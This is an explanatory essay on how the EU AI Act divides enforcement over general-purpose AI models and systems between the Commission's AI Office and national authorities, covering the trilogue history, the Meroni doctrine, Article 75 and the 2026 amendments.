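Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, argued during the talks that the big companies are too powerful for any member state to handle alone. *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (Waem and Demircan, 2023) quotes the remark as a sign that the legislators wanted to learn from competition and data protection law.

The evidence for Tudorache's claim is mixed. Ireland, a country of about five million people, fined WhatsApp €225 million, more than the Commission has fined X or Temu. But Ireland's draft decision had proposed a much smaller fine, and other national authorities pressed it to raise the amount through the European Data Protection Board. That is close to Tudorache's point, which emphasized a member state acting alone.

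A central regulator has more leverage over providers because it can order a model withdrawn from the whole EU. If a small country bans a model, the provider may decide to leave that market. However, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that providers "with deep pockets" can still use the courts to delay the stricter rules for models with systemic risk. They expect disputes over classification like those that Zalando and Amazon started under the Digital Services Act.

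The Commission also needs national authorities if a company refuses to cooperate. It can fine the company, but according to legal research cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, it cannot use physical force without national help. This limit would make little difference for the Seattle company, which has no premises in the EU to enter.

#### One office for companies and foreign governments to talk to

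Waem and Demircan, lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, argued before the deal that a more central approach than the GDPR's would give companies more legal certainty, and that fragmented enforcement could scare away investors and developers. Central enforcement does help a provider that would otherwise have to explain the same training run to several authorities. But they give no investment figures for the second claim, so it is hard to say how much enforcement affects where companies build AI.

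Providers have a single supervisor only for their Chapter V duties. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, points out that data protection authorities were already issuing guidance on AI and taking enforcement action before the Act was final. The Irish authority can still investigate how OpenAI uses personal data to train a model. Since 31 August 2026, the Commission has also listed ChatGPT, which has 159 million monthly users, as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI deals with the Commission under that law too.

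A single office also makes international cooperation easier. Foreign safety institutes want to compare test methods with someone in Europe, and doing so with 27 authorities would be awkward. The AI Office has an adviser for international affairs, and *The EU AI Office is established*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists international cooperation among the tasks in the Office's founding decision. *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's directory of AI policies, describes the Office as the EU's "primary institutional voice" on AI policy. Christoph adds that the EU belongs to an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, alongside the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea.

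Cooperation with foreign institutes is the weakest reason for giving the Commission exclusive powers. It requires technical staff and permission to share information, but not the power to fine anyone. France is also a member of the institutes' network in its own right, so the EU does not have a single representative there.

### What national enforcement would have offered

Under the principle of subsidiarity in the EU's treaties, where the EU and the member states share power, the EU should act only if the member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can do it better. Central enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models probably passes this test, because one country's decision about a model affects companies that use it in other member states.

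National authorities know things about their own countries and industries that officials in Brussels may not. Novelli and colleagues give the example of banks, which have used machine learning for decades. Banking supervisors have a lot of experience testing those models, particularly since the 2008 financial crisis. This knowledge is most useful for judging a product in use, such as a system that decides who gets a loan, and the Act leaves most of those products with national authorities. It is less useful for checking how a company in California tested a model before release. But a national authority may well be the first to notice faults that appear in particular languages or places.

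The best argument for national enforcement is that if one authority neglects a problem, another can pursue it. If the French authority ignored the Paris hospital, French speakers in Belgium or Luxembourg could complain to their own authorities, and either could start a case. Under Article 88, national authorities and the scientific panel can only prompt the AI Office to act, so no other authority can take up a problem that the Office ignores.

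The same could happen with the company's own app. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 161* reproduces the Act's reasoning that if one provider supplies both the model and the system, the AI Office should supervise the system too, to avoid overlapping competences. Overlap wastes effort when every authority is doing its job, but it also lets another authority act when one has too few staff or is under political pressure. The legislators gave up that protection for the model rules to make enforcement consistent.

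The GDPR's lead authorities have a similar weakness, since other authorities usually have to wait for the lead authority's draft decision. Ordinary market surveillance therefore supports the case for national enforcement better than the GDPR does, because no authority has to wait for another.

### Eight contact points out of 27

By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name its authorities for the AI Act and a single point of contact. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states.

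The duties for model providers began to apply on the same day. If national authorities had been responsible for enforcing them, a provider checking the list seven months later would have found no contact in 19 countries. The delay is good evidence that many governments would have been late to set up enforcement, and that it would have started unevenly.

The Commission's published list of national contact points is poor evidence that national authorities would have been incapable. A country could be missing from the list and still have a working authority, and even the eight countries on it may have had only a few staff. Gardhouse and colleagues found that governments were still settling the structure and size of their authorities in 2026, but Germany's plan for 100 posts does not suggest indifference.

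Governments also had less reason to hurry than if they had been responsible for enforcing the model rules. Their largest task, supervising high-risk systems, was not due to begin until August 2026, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it. Governments' delays in naming authorities also cannot explain the choice negotiators made in 2023, two years before the deadline.

### Designs in between

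Instead of 27 separate investigators or one exclusive enforcer, the legislators could have given each provider a lead national authority, as the GDPR does. This would have reduced duplication, and most countries would not have needed a specialist team. But it would probably have made one country, Ireland, responsible for regulating much of the American AI industry. Of the 24 companies on the Commission's list under the Digital Services Act, 12 have an Irish national regulator, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seattle company would have had no lead authority unless the law had assigned one through its representative.

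Joint investigations would have let national authorities share the work while keeping their powers, but they could still have reached different decisions. In the ChatGPT task force, the authorities agreed on questions to ask OpenAI, but each remained free to reach its own conclusions. A joint team that could issue one binding decision would work better, but it would need someone to settle its internal disagreements, probably an EU body.

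The office that Parliament's lead negotiators suggested before the trilogue could have played part of that role. According to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, it would have streamlined enforcement and settled disputes over which authority should handle a cross-border case. This could have stopped France and Spain from investigating the same model separately, but it would not have given either country the staff to investigate it well.

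EU competition law may offer the best compromise. Waem and Demircan describe its enforcement as mainly central for cases that meet certain criteria, although a reform in force since 2004 gave national authorities a larger part. National authorities apply the same EU rules as the Commission, but lose the power to act on a case if the Commission opens its own. Under such a system, the AI Office would deal with the Seattle company as it does now, but the French authority could step in if the Office declined.

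A reserve power for national authorities would have preserved the second chance at enforcement that Article 88 removes. It would also have made enforcement less predictable for providers, because a national authority could still have acted after the AI Office decided to leave a model alone. To use the power, a national authority would have needed people able to test the model, which would have brought back some of the duplication that central enforcement was supposed to avoid. France and Germany might have paid for such a team, but most smaller countries probably would not have, so the second chance would have depended on two or three governments.

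## Why a Commission department and not an independent EU agency?

The EU could have made an independent agency the central enforcer. It already has such agencies for medicines, food safety and financial markets, and in June 2023 Parliament voted for an AI Office of the same kind. By December, Parliament had accepted an Office inside the Commission instead. That Office is less independent than the one Parliament wanted, but it has far more power over model providers, because Parliament had planned to leave fines and orders to national authorities.

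### Parliament's AI Office

In November 2022, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's lead negotiators, proposed an AI Office to replace the planned AI Board. The Office would have been a separate legal entity with its own budget and staff, accountable to Parliament and the Council. Competition Policy International described it as almost a full EU agency.

The Office's main job would have been to help national authorities, and its strongest power would have been to make binding decisions in disputes between them. If the French and Spanish authorities both claimed a case about a recruitment tool, the Office would have had three months to decide which of them was responsible. It would also have trained national staff, given opinions on technical standards and reported each year on how the law was working. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month, so it is not surprising that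 the plan dealt with disputes over AI systems rather than with the companies behind the models.

Members of Parliament discussed the law in a long session on 15 February 2023, and nine days later the lead negotiators circulated a version with a much smaller Office. In *MEPs extend ban on social scoring, reduce AI Office role*, Luca Bertuzzi (2023) reported that the Office would support joint investigations and collect expertise. If national authorities disagreed about a dangerous AI system that broke the rules, the Commission would make the binding decision. The Office would settle such disagreements only if the system followed the rules but was still dangerous. Bertuzzi called this split inconsistent and thought it probably came from political bargaining. Parliament's negotiators were therefore already moving power from the independent body to the Commission eight months before the Spanish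 Presidency suggested putting the Office inside the Commission.

Parliament adopted its final version in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The full text (European Parliament, 2023) would have made the Office an "independent body of the Union" with legal personality and a seat in Brussels. A management board would have adopted its budget and appointed an executive director, who could not take instructions from any government or other body. Each member state's national authority would have had one vote on the board, and the Commission would have sat on it without a vote.

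By then the Office's tasks covered foundation models, as general-purpose models were called at the time. It would have monitored these models and held regular compliance talks with their developers, which national authorities could attend. It would also have issued guidelines on what counts as a "large training run", recorded known large training runs and published an annual report on the development and use of foundation models.

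Parliament's text would have left enforcement with the member states. It applied the EU's market surveillance regulation to foundation models and gave national authorities the powers that go with it. In a cross-border case, the authority of the country "where the infringement took place" would have taken the lead. For the Seattle company whose model misreads decimal commas, that could have been France, where the hospital noticed the fault, but the same fault would have occurred in Italy and Spain. If the company had failed to document its model, it would be hard to say in which country the infringement took place.

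Parliament wanted an independent office and national enforcement, while the Spanish Presidency wanted central enforcement and an office in the Commission. No institution's published position in 2023 included an independent agency with its own power to fine model providers. Negotiators could have combined Parliament's independent office with the Presidency's central enforcement, but they would have had to design most of the agency during the last weeks of the talks.

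### The case for an agency, and the cost

DIGITAL SME, an association of small digital companies, was among the supporters of the 2022 plan. Its paper *The case for an EU AI Agency* argued that the EU needed a central body of experts from the member states because AI was advancing quickly and was hard to understand. The agency could train national authorities and make binding decisions on technical standards and on sandboxes, the supervised environments in which companies test new AI. It could also help small companies navigate the rules and get funding, which the association thought would make Europe less dependent on AI from elsewhere.

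Most of this is an argument for central expertise, which a Commission department can also supply. DIGITAL SME wanted the agency to promote European AI companies as well as enforce the law. Some supporters of an agency were therefore asking for the same combination of roles that can raise concerns about the Commission.

The association's comparisons of the agency to ENISA and Euratom also give its case little support. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, mainly advises and supports other bodies, and the inspectors who check civil nuclear material for Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, work for the Commission.

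The main political objection was cost. According to Competition Policy International, conservative members of Parliament had already resisted an AI agency for budgetary reasons. Bertuzzi suggested that worries about resources might also explain the cuts of February 2023, and DIGITAL SME acknowledged the concern. None of these sources gives a figure. An agency needs its own director, board, premises, recruitment and accounts, and these fixed costs take up a larger share of a small body's budget. The objection was therefore reasonable, though the cost would have been tiny compared with the EU budget.

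### What the law allows an agency to decide

The legal objection to an independent agency goes back to a 1958 Court of Justice ruling that limited the delegation of powers to separate bodies. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let such bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to even out the price of scrap metal, and an Italian steel company called Meroni had challenged its bill.

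Under the Meroni doctrine, an EU institution may delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" (Simoncini, 2025, *Eroding Meroni*). The institution must supervise their use, and courts must be able to review it. The institution may not give another body so much discretion that the body ends up making economic policy. In Romano (1981), the Court of Justice added that an administrative body could not adopt acts with the force of law.

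One reason for these limits is that the treaties divide power among the EU's institutions, and delegation could upset that balance. Another was the risk that nobody could challenge an agency's acts in court. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) points out that this second reason is now weaker, because the Lisbon Treaty expressly lets courts review agencies' acts.

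The Court relaxed the doctrine in 2014, in a case about short selling. A short seller sells shares that it does not own, hoping to profit if the price falls. A 2012 EU regulation allowed an agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. The British government argued that this gave ESMA too much political discretion.

The press release *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014) summarises why the Court disagreed. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or financial stability, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, notify national authorities and review each measure at least every three months. These conditions made the power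 precise enough for judges to check. The Court also accepted that ESMA could address decisions to individual market participants.

A more recent case makes agencies look weaker. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged for Banco Santander to buy Banco Popular for one euro. The Commission approved the plan less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors said the Commission had rubber-stamped the agency's decision.

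In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the technical and discretionary parts of such a plan were inseparable, so anyone challenging the plan had to challenge the Commission's approval rather than the agency's decision. Simoncini concludes that two models now coexist. In one, an agency decides for itself under strict conditions, and in the other, its assessments need the Commission's endorsement. The ruling came six months after the deal on the AI Act, so it cannot explain the negotiators' choice, but it would matter to anyone designing an AI agency now.

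The table applies these cases to the Commission's main powers over model providers. No court has considered the question, so the last column is an informed guess.

| Power | Discretion involved | Could an agency hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Little | Yes |
| Test a model | Some, over when and how to test | Yes |
| Designate a model as having systemic risk | Moderate, under criteria in the Act | Probably |
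| Fine a provider | Moderate, up to a legal maximum | Probably, if the law said how to set the amount |
| Withdraw a model from the market | Wide, because many businesses may depend on it | Perhaps, with strict conditions or the Commission's approval |
| Change the computing threshold for systemic risk | Wide | No, because the treaties reserve delegated acts for the Commission |

The doctrine therefore limited what an agency could do but did not rule one out. ESMA already supervises credit rating agencies and can fine them for offences, and in amounts, set out in EU law. Within a week of the AI Act deal, Parliament and the Council also agreed on the powers of a new agency, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which will directly supervise some financial companies and be able to fine them. The same institutions were evidently willing to create a strong agency when they thought it was worth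 the effort. The Presidency cited existing resources and cost as its reasons for using the Commission, not a legal obstacle.

### The decision of January 2024

The Commission adopted its decision on the AI Office on 24 January 2024, 47 days after the political deal on the AI Act. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* describes an earlier draft that placed the Office inside the Commission but gave it a separate budget line. Officials were still discussing how much autonomy the Office would have, and whether it would have its own political objectives or be an extension of the unit already working on the Act.

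The European Commission's final decision mentions no separate budget line. The AI Office's permanent officials were either already doing this work in the digital policy department or were reassigned from elsewhere within it. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays for the Office's other staff and its running costs. According to a footnote, the AI Office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules. European Offices, such as the Commission's anti-fraud office, OLAF, have their own lines in the budget.

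The decision also makes the Office responsible for promoting AI. The Office must support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness and growth.

The AI Act later confirmed this arrangement. Parliament's text had opened its governance chapter by establishing the Office as a body in its own right. In the final Act, the article headed "AI Office" instead requires the Commission to develop EU expertise "through the AI Office" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 64*). The Office has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts or employ anyone in its own name.

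France wanted to host the Office. When the member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 2 February 2024, the French economy ministry said it would be closely involved in the Office's work wherever it was based, since "it is a service and not an agency", as Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported. But France would have had more formal influence over an agency, because under Parliament's plan the French authority would have voted on the Office's director and budget. In the final design, France has a seat on the AI Board, which can only advise, so France has to persuade the Commission if it wants to be closely involved.

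### What the Commission offered that an agency could not

The clearest advantage of using a Commission department was speed. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority was legally established in June 2024, opened a year later and will begin direct supervision only in 2028. An AI agency on the same schedule would not have been ready until about two years after the enforcement powers start in August 2026. The Commission also had officials who had worked on the Act since before the 2021 proposal and could start on guidelines and the code of practice as soon as the Office opened.

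But speed is a better reason for starting the AI Office inside the Commission than for keeping it there. The Commission often runs a new agency until it can operate on its own, and the legislators could have set a date for the AI Office to become independent. Instead, they only required the Commission to report by August 2029 on whether an agency might be needed.

The Commission's power to fine companies is also more legally secure than an agency's would be. The Commission has fined companies under competition law for decades, and the Meroni doctrine does not restrict an institution that uses its own powers. A provider can still contest the facts or the amount of a fine. If an agency had imposed the fine, the provider could also have argued that the legislators had no right to give an agency so much discretion. That argument might have failed, given the ESMA judgment, but it could have delayed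 the first big fine for years. Simoncini expects more strategic litigation of this kind as agencies take on more work.

By choosing a Commission department, the legislators gave up Parliament's proposal for a director who could refuse instructions and had a legal basis for resisting pressure. The head of the AI Office instead works within the ordinary hierarchy of the Commission, which is also responsible for EU trade and industrial policy. This may or may not have weakened enforcement.

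An agency would also have had its own budget, which the Commission could not quietly spend on something else. This protection would have been limited, because Parliament and the Council would still have set the EU's contribution each year. The AI Office also depends on their decisions, as well as on how its department divides posts and money.

### Novelli and colleagues' proposal

Soon after the Act became law, Novelli and colleagues recommended turning the AI Office into an agency with its own legal identity, like the European Food Safety Authority or the European Medicines Agency. They thought this would give the Office a clearer mission, more freedom from the Commission's political agenda and the authority to make binding decisions that companies could challenge in court.

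The agencies they cite as examples come closer to the independence they want than to the powers they want. The food safety agency gives scientific advice and leaves the decisions to others. The medicines agency assesses new drugs, but the Commission formally authorises them. An AI agency designed like either one would investigate a provider and then send its conclusions to the Commission, much as the AI Office does now. The public might more easily see, though, when the Commission had rejected the agency's advice.

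Novelli and colleagues also see drawbacks to an agency. It could drift away from EU policy, become isolated from other regulators, or limit its workload by accepting only cases about "pure AI" and turning away products that combine AI with something else. They suggest regular evaluations, perhaps by the Commission, and a unit inside the Commission with some of the same expertise to monitor the agency. This arrangement comes close to the hybrid of department and agency that they describe as the most robust design. It would also require hiring more specialists, who are already scarce.

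Research on EU agencies suggests that an agency might be only modestly more independent than a Commission department. EU agencies deal mainly with their "parent" departments in the Commission, so an AI agency would probably stay close to the digital policy department whatever its legal status.

They also worry about secrecy, because the Office's influence on the Commission's decisions is hard to trace from outside and the EU's rules on access to documents let institutions withhold papers to protect a company's commercial interests. They want the Commission to read that exception narrowly. An agency would not remove the problem, since Parliament's text applied the same access rules to the independent Office it proposed. They also mention similar complaints about Frontex, the EU's border agency, which already has the legal independence they recommend.

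When the legislators amended the Act in 2026, they kept the Office in the Commission and gave it more to supervise. A smaller reform than creating an agency could still follow the example of OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. OLAF is part of the Commission, but EU law forbids its director-general from taking instructions about investigations from any government or institution, including the Commission. A similar rule for the AI Office would protect its investigators while leaving fines to the Commission, so it would avoid the Meroni problem and the cost of a new agency. The Commission could still drop a case after the investigation, but it would have to overrule a finding that it had not been able to influence.

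## Which cases stay with national authorities?

The Commission's exclusive power over general-purpose models does not cover most AI systems that companies build with them. Article 75 of the AI Act divides supervision of these systems between the AI Office and national authorities, mainly according to who built them. If the same company built the model and the system, the AI Office normally supervises both. If another company built the system, a national authority supervises it and can ask the Commission for help with the model. The legislators extended the AI Office's share in July 2026, over the objections of several governments.

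### The line in Article 75

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems:

- Systems based on a general-purpose model, where the same provider developed both, or where the two providers belong to the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group).
- Systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act.

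The AI Office's exclusive authority covers the provider of the system but usually not the deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system in its work. If an employment agency in Lisbon uses ChatGPT to sort job applications, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and the Portuguese authority supervises the agency. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or part of the provider's group.

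### A chatbot from the company that made the model

The Act requires providers of generative systems to add machine-readable marks that identify their output as artificial, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. If ChatGPT produced images without these marks, the AI Office would act against OpenAI under Article 75(1), because OpenAI made both ChatGPT and GPT-5. If the investigation showed that OpenAI had also broken its duties concerning GPT-5, the Commission could act on that under Article 88. One body can therefore investigate a problem in both the app and the model, which is the best argument for this part of the arrangement.

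ChatGPT also falls into the second group, because the Commission has designated it as a very large online search engine. According to the recitals of the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the first step in assessing such a system is the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act already requires. They also let officials use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without OpenAI's agreement, the Commission's two teams might have to ask it for the same document separately, even though the Commission enforces both laws.

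The more serious danger is that the AI Office does nothing. Someone in Lisbon who notices the missing marks can complain to the Office about ChatGPT, but the Act gives members of the public no right to complain about the GPT-5 model. The Portuguese authority cannot open its own case against OpenAI. Under Article 75(2a), it can send the Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and lists the provisions it thinks OpenAI has broken. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. If the Office declines, Article 75 does not allow the Portuguese authority to proceed alone.

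Even sending the request could be difficult, because it has to go through the country's single point of contact. One version of the list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* included no contact point for Portugal, Germany or France. Three of the eight contact points it listed still needed final adoption by their governments.

If a competitor built a similar chatbot on GPT-5 and its images had the same fault, national authorities would supervise that chatbot, because the competitor did not make the model. If the competitor later replaced GPT-5 with a model of its own, supervision would move to the AI Office, even if users noticed no difference.

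This division is less strict for general-purpose chatbots that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Under Article 75(2), national authorities that have good reason to think such a chatbot breaks the rules must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it. The paragraph contains no procedure for resolving disagreements about the result.

### A bank's credit-scoring tool

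Suppose a bank in Vienna builds a tool on GPT-5 that estimates how likely loan applicants are to repay. The Act classes this use as high-risk. The AI Office has no exclusive power over the tool because the bank made the system and OpenAI made the model.

Article 74 of the AI Act gives the case to the national authority that already supervises the bank under financial law. Austria may choose a different authority if it ensures coordination. The financial supervisor can examine the tool's documentation and the data the bank used to develop and test it. It can also see the tool's source code, but only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks were insufficient.

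These powers work well for anything the bank holds, but OpenAI holds GPT-5's training data and internal test results. Suppose the tool gives lower scores to applicants with foreign surnames, and the bias comes from GPT-5. The supervisor can order the bank to correct the tool or stop using it, but it cannot order OpenAI to change the model. The Commission could do that only if it had grounds under the model rules, which it may not have.

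According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act requires OpenAI to give the bank the information it needs to comply, which arguably includes information about bias. It is uncertain whether this kind of discrimination counts as a systemic risk, which would place stricter duties on OpenAI. If regulators decide that the problem comes from how the bank uses the model, they could fail to scrutinize the model itself, where a correction would do the most good. The bank would have to repair or abandon its tool, while the bias remained in GPT-5 for every other customer.

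As a downstream provider, the bank can itself complain to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published two days before the enforcement powers took effect, covers alleged breaches of the main duties on model providers. The bank has good reason to complain if OpenAI withholds information, but less reason to draw attention to a bias that its own tool has already passed on to customers.

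If OpenAI instead sold the bank a finished credit-scoring tool built on GPT-5, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI as the provider, while the Austrian financial supervisor would still supervise the bank as the deployer. The two authorities would have to work out whether any fault lay in the tool or in how the bank used it.

### A national investigation that stalls

The third case concerns the Lyon company whose recruitment tool runs on GPT-5. The French authority suspects that the tool marks down people who have taken time off to raise children. The authority has found nothing wrong in the company's software, so it asks OpenAI how it tested GPT-5 for this kind of bias, but OpenAI refuses to answer.

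The French authority keeps its case against the Lyon company, but it needs the AI Office's help to get the information. Under Article 75(3), it must first make "all appropriate efforts" to obtain the information itself. If those efforts fail, it can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office must supply the relevant information within 30 days.

This right is useful, but it has two weaknesses. The Office decides what is relevant, although the French officials know more about the tool they are investigating. The Office may also lack the information and have to get it from OpenAI, and the European Commission prefers to begin with talks. A few rounds of talks could easily take longer than the 30 days allowed, and Article 75 sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

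Article 88(2) is broader and lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers. The French authority could, for example, ask the Commission to test GPT-5 instead of only passing on OpenAI's documents. It could also use this route if the product were not high-risk. But Article 88(2), as activeMind.legal reproduces it, sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to explain a refusal.

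| Article | What a national authority can request | What it must receive |
|---|---|---|
| 75(2a) | Action against a provider or deployer under the AI Office's exclusive supervision | A decision to act, or reasons for not acting, within four months |
| 75(3) | Information about a model, to finish investigating a high-risk system | What the AI Office considers relevant, within 30 days |
| 88(2) | Use of the Commission's powers over a model provider | The article does not specify |

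National authorities therefore have a clearer right to an answer about ChatGPT, which is a system, than about GPT-5, which is a model. In 2026 the legislators added the four-month deadline for systems but left Article 88, which covers models, unchanged.

This case and the bank's are unlikely to arise in quite this form before 2 December 2027, when the main duties for these high-risk systems begin. Until then, nobody will know how often national investigations depend on information about the model, or how quickly the AI Office can supply it.

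### How the AI omnibus moved the line

The 2024 version of Article 75, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office powers over a system only if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. It did not make those powers exclusive or mention online platforms. If one subsidiary of a corporate group provided a model and another provided the chatbot built on it, the group could also argue that they were different providers and that the chatbot therefore fell outside the AI Office's powers.

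On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed making the AI Office's competence over AI systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model exclusive, and extending it to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission planned to define the Office's enforcement powers over these systems, including the power to impose fines, in a later implementing act. National governments would have voted on that act, but they would have given up their own authority over these systems before knowing exactly what powers the Office would have.

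#### The governments' objections

By the end of January 2026, Italy, Germany and other countries were resisting EU plans to centralize enforcement of AI law, arguing that this would undermine national regulators (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*). They wanted to limit the Commission's new powers, clarify who was responsible for what, and exclude sensitive areas.

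Cyprus, which held the Council Presidency, produced a second compromise text in February. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that the first compromise would have required the AI Office to open proceedings if it reasonably suspected a breach. The second only allowed it to. The second text also gave the Office's inspectors broad access to companies' premises, documents and staff, similar to the access they would have in a competition case. The governments were therefore giving the Office stronger powers while making it easier for the Office not to use them. This would not ease fears that Brussels might neglect a case, but it makes sense if the governments mainly worried about unclear or unlimited powers.

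Opposition varied among the twenty-one governments that commented on the February text. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records that Denmark was positive about it overall. Germany described its views as preliminary. Ireland wanted a separate definition of "financial institution", perhaps as a list of the relevant laws.

The Council's negotiating position, agreed on 13 March, kept the AI Office's exclusive competence. But it also wrote the Office's powers into the law itself and listed exceptions, so the governments that had objected to centralisation obtained limits on it.

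#### Parliament's alternative

The main challenge to exclusivity then came from Parliament. Its March position, adopted by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, would have let a national authority act on AI in a very large platform or search engine if the Commission had not opened proceedings for the same infringement. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives this role to the authority in the country where the provider has its main establishment or legal representative, which for many American companies would have been Ireland.

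This was close to the reserve power national authorities have under EU competition law. It would have provided a second chance if the Commission ignored a problem, but normally only one country could have used it, so the Lisbon complainant would still have depended on a foreign authority.

The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note dated 17 April, says the two institutions' approaches to the AI Office's role differ only on whether that role should be exclusive. Parliament was now defending a role for national authorities, while the governments' joint position was to keep them out. The note asks governments whether they could accept Parliament's approach for systems whose provider also made the model, and warns that doing so would require more work to explain how national and EU action fit together.

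The negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but reached a deal only in May. A legal analysis on the website Mondaq attributes the delay to a disagreement about products covered by EU safety laws. This suggests the division of enforcement was not the hardest issue to settle.

#### The final text

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They keep the AI Office's exclusive competence, give national authorities no reserve power, and close the gap for corporate groups.

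National authorities received more information and some procedural rights in return. The Council's March position already allowed them to ask the Office to look into a case, but it set no deadline for a reply. The four-month deadline and the duty to give reasons were probably the concession to Parliament, although the published documents do not confirm this. If the Office opens a case after such a request, it must report major developments to the country that asked. The Office must also notify the national authority before it bans or restricts a system on that country's market.

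A provider under the AI Office's supervision must report serious incidents involving a high-risk system to the Office, which passes the information to the country where the provider or its representative is based. If a high-risk system from a company based in Ireland harmed someone in Portugal, the Office would have to inform the Irish authority, but Article 75 does not require it to inform the Portuguese one.

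The legislators also set out the Commission's main powers in the law itself, rejecting the option of letting the Commission define them later. The new Articles 75a to 75d let the AI Office investigate, inspect business premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. The Commission can still adopt more detailed rules on, for example, access to the case file. The Commission originally proposed that it could test certain high-risk systems itself before they reached the market, but the final law requires it to entrust that work to notified bodies, the independent organisations that check whether products meet EU rules.

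### What the exceptions protect

The final law leaves some systems with national authorities even when one company made both the system and the model. The recitals explain that this is mainly because other specialised authorities already supervise them. The exceptions cover:

- products under existing EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts
- AI in critical infrastructure
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities or financial institutions
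- AI used in the administration of justice

The exception for police, borders and finance is narrow because it depends on who provides the system. It would cover a bank that trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit-scoring tool on it, but few banks are likely to do that. If Mistral sold a police force an analysis tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise Mistral, and a national authority would supervise the police. If an investigation by the Office involved police data, the national authority would have to assist the Office.

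The exception is also clumsily worded. It applies to systems from these three kinds of institution "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions. If the condition applied to all three, the exception would cover almost no police or border authority systems. The legislators presumably meant the condition to apply only to financial institutions, as a similar condition did in the Council's March text.

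These exceptions apply only to the first group in Article 75, systems made by the provider of the underlying model, and not to the second, AI in very large platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI that EU institutions use, so the Commission does not supervise itself.

### Why governments resisted this time

In 2023 the member states gave up little when they accepted central control of models, because the rules were new and no national authority had been enforcing them. The Spanish Presidency had also promised that national supervision of AI systems would continue. In 2025 the Commission proposed going back on part of that promise, in areas where countries already had banking supervisors, police oversight bodies and product inspectors.

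The recitals of the 2026 law also cite the Commission's exclusive competence over models to justify giving it wider control of systems, which they present as a way to increase "coherence, clarity and effectiveness". A government that accepted the 2023 deal because it covered only models had some reason to worry that the same argument would be used to centralise more enforcement.

The general case for a central supervisor is still fairly strong for ChatGPT, which is much the same in every member state. It is weaker for tools used by banks, employers and courts, because national authorities often know more about those institutions and the laws they follow. The exceptions only partly reflect this difference. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on GPT-5, it would compete directly with the Lyon company's tool and could treat applicants just as unfairly. The French authority would investigate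 the Lyon company itself, but it would have to ask the AI Office to investigate OpenAI, which would add to the Office's work.

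## How can the AI Office obtain information and test a model?

The AI Office can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and, under certain conditions, test the model itself. Articles 89 to 92 of the AI Act give it these powers, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds detailed rules.

The Seattle company from the earlier example sells a model that sometimes reads "2,5 mg" in French text as 25 mg. A hospital in Paris has noticed the fault, and a company in Lyon has built a medical app on the model. Both want the AI Office to investigate.

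### What can start an inquiry

The AI Office can start an inquiry without waiting for a complaint, for example after an official reads about a fault in a model in a newspaper. Article 89 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) lets the Office monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they follow approved codes of practice.

The hospital cannot complain formally, because the European Commission's general public form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, does not cover breaches of model providers' duties. The hospital could ask the French market surveillance authority to refer the matter to the Commission.

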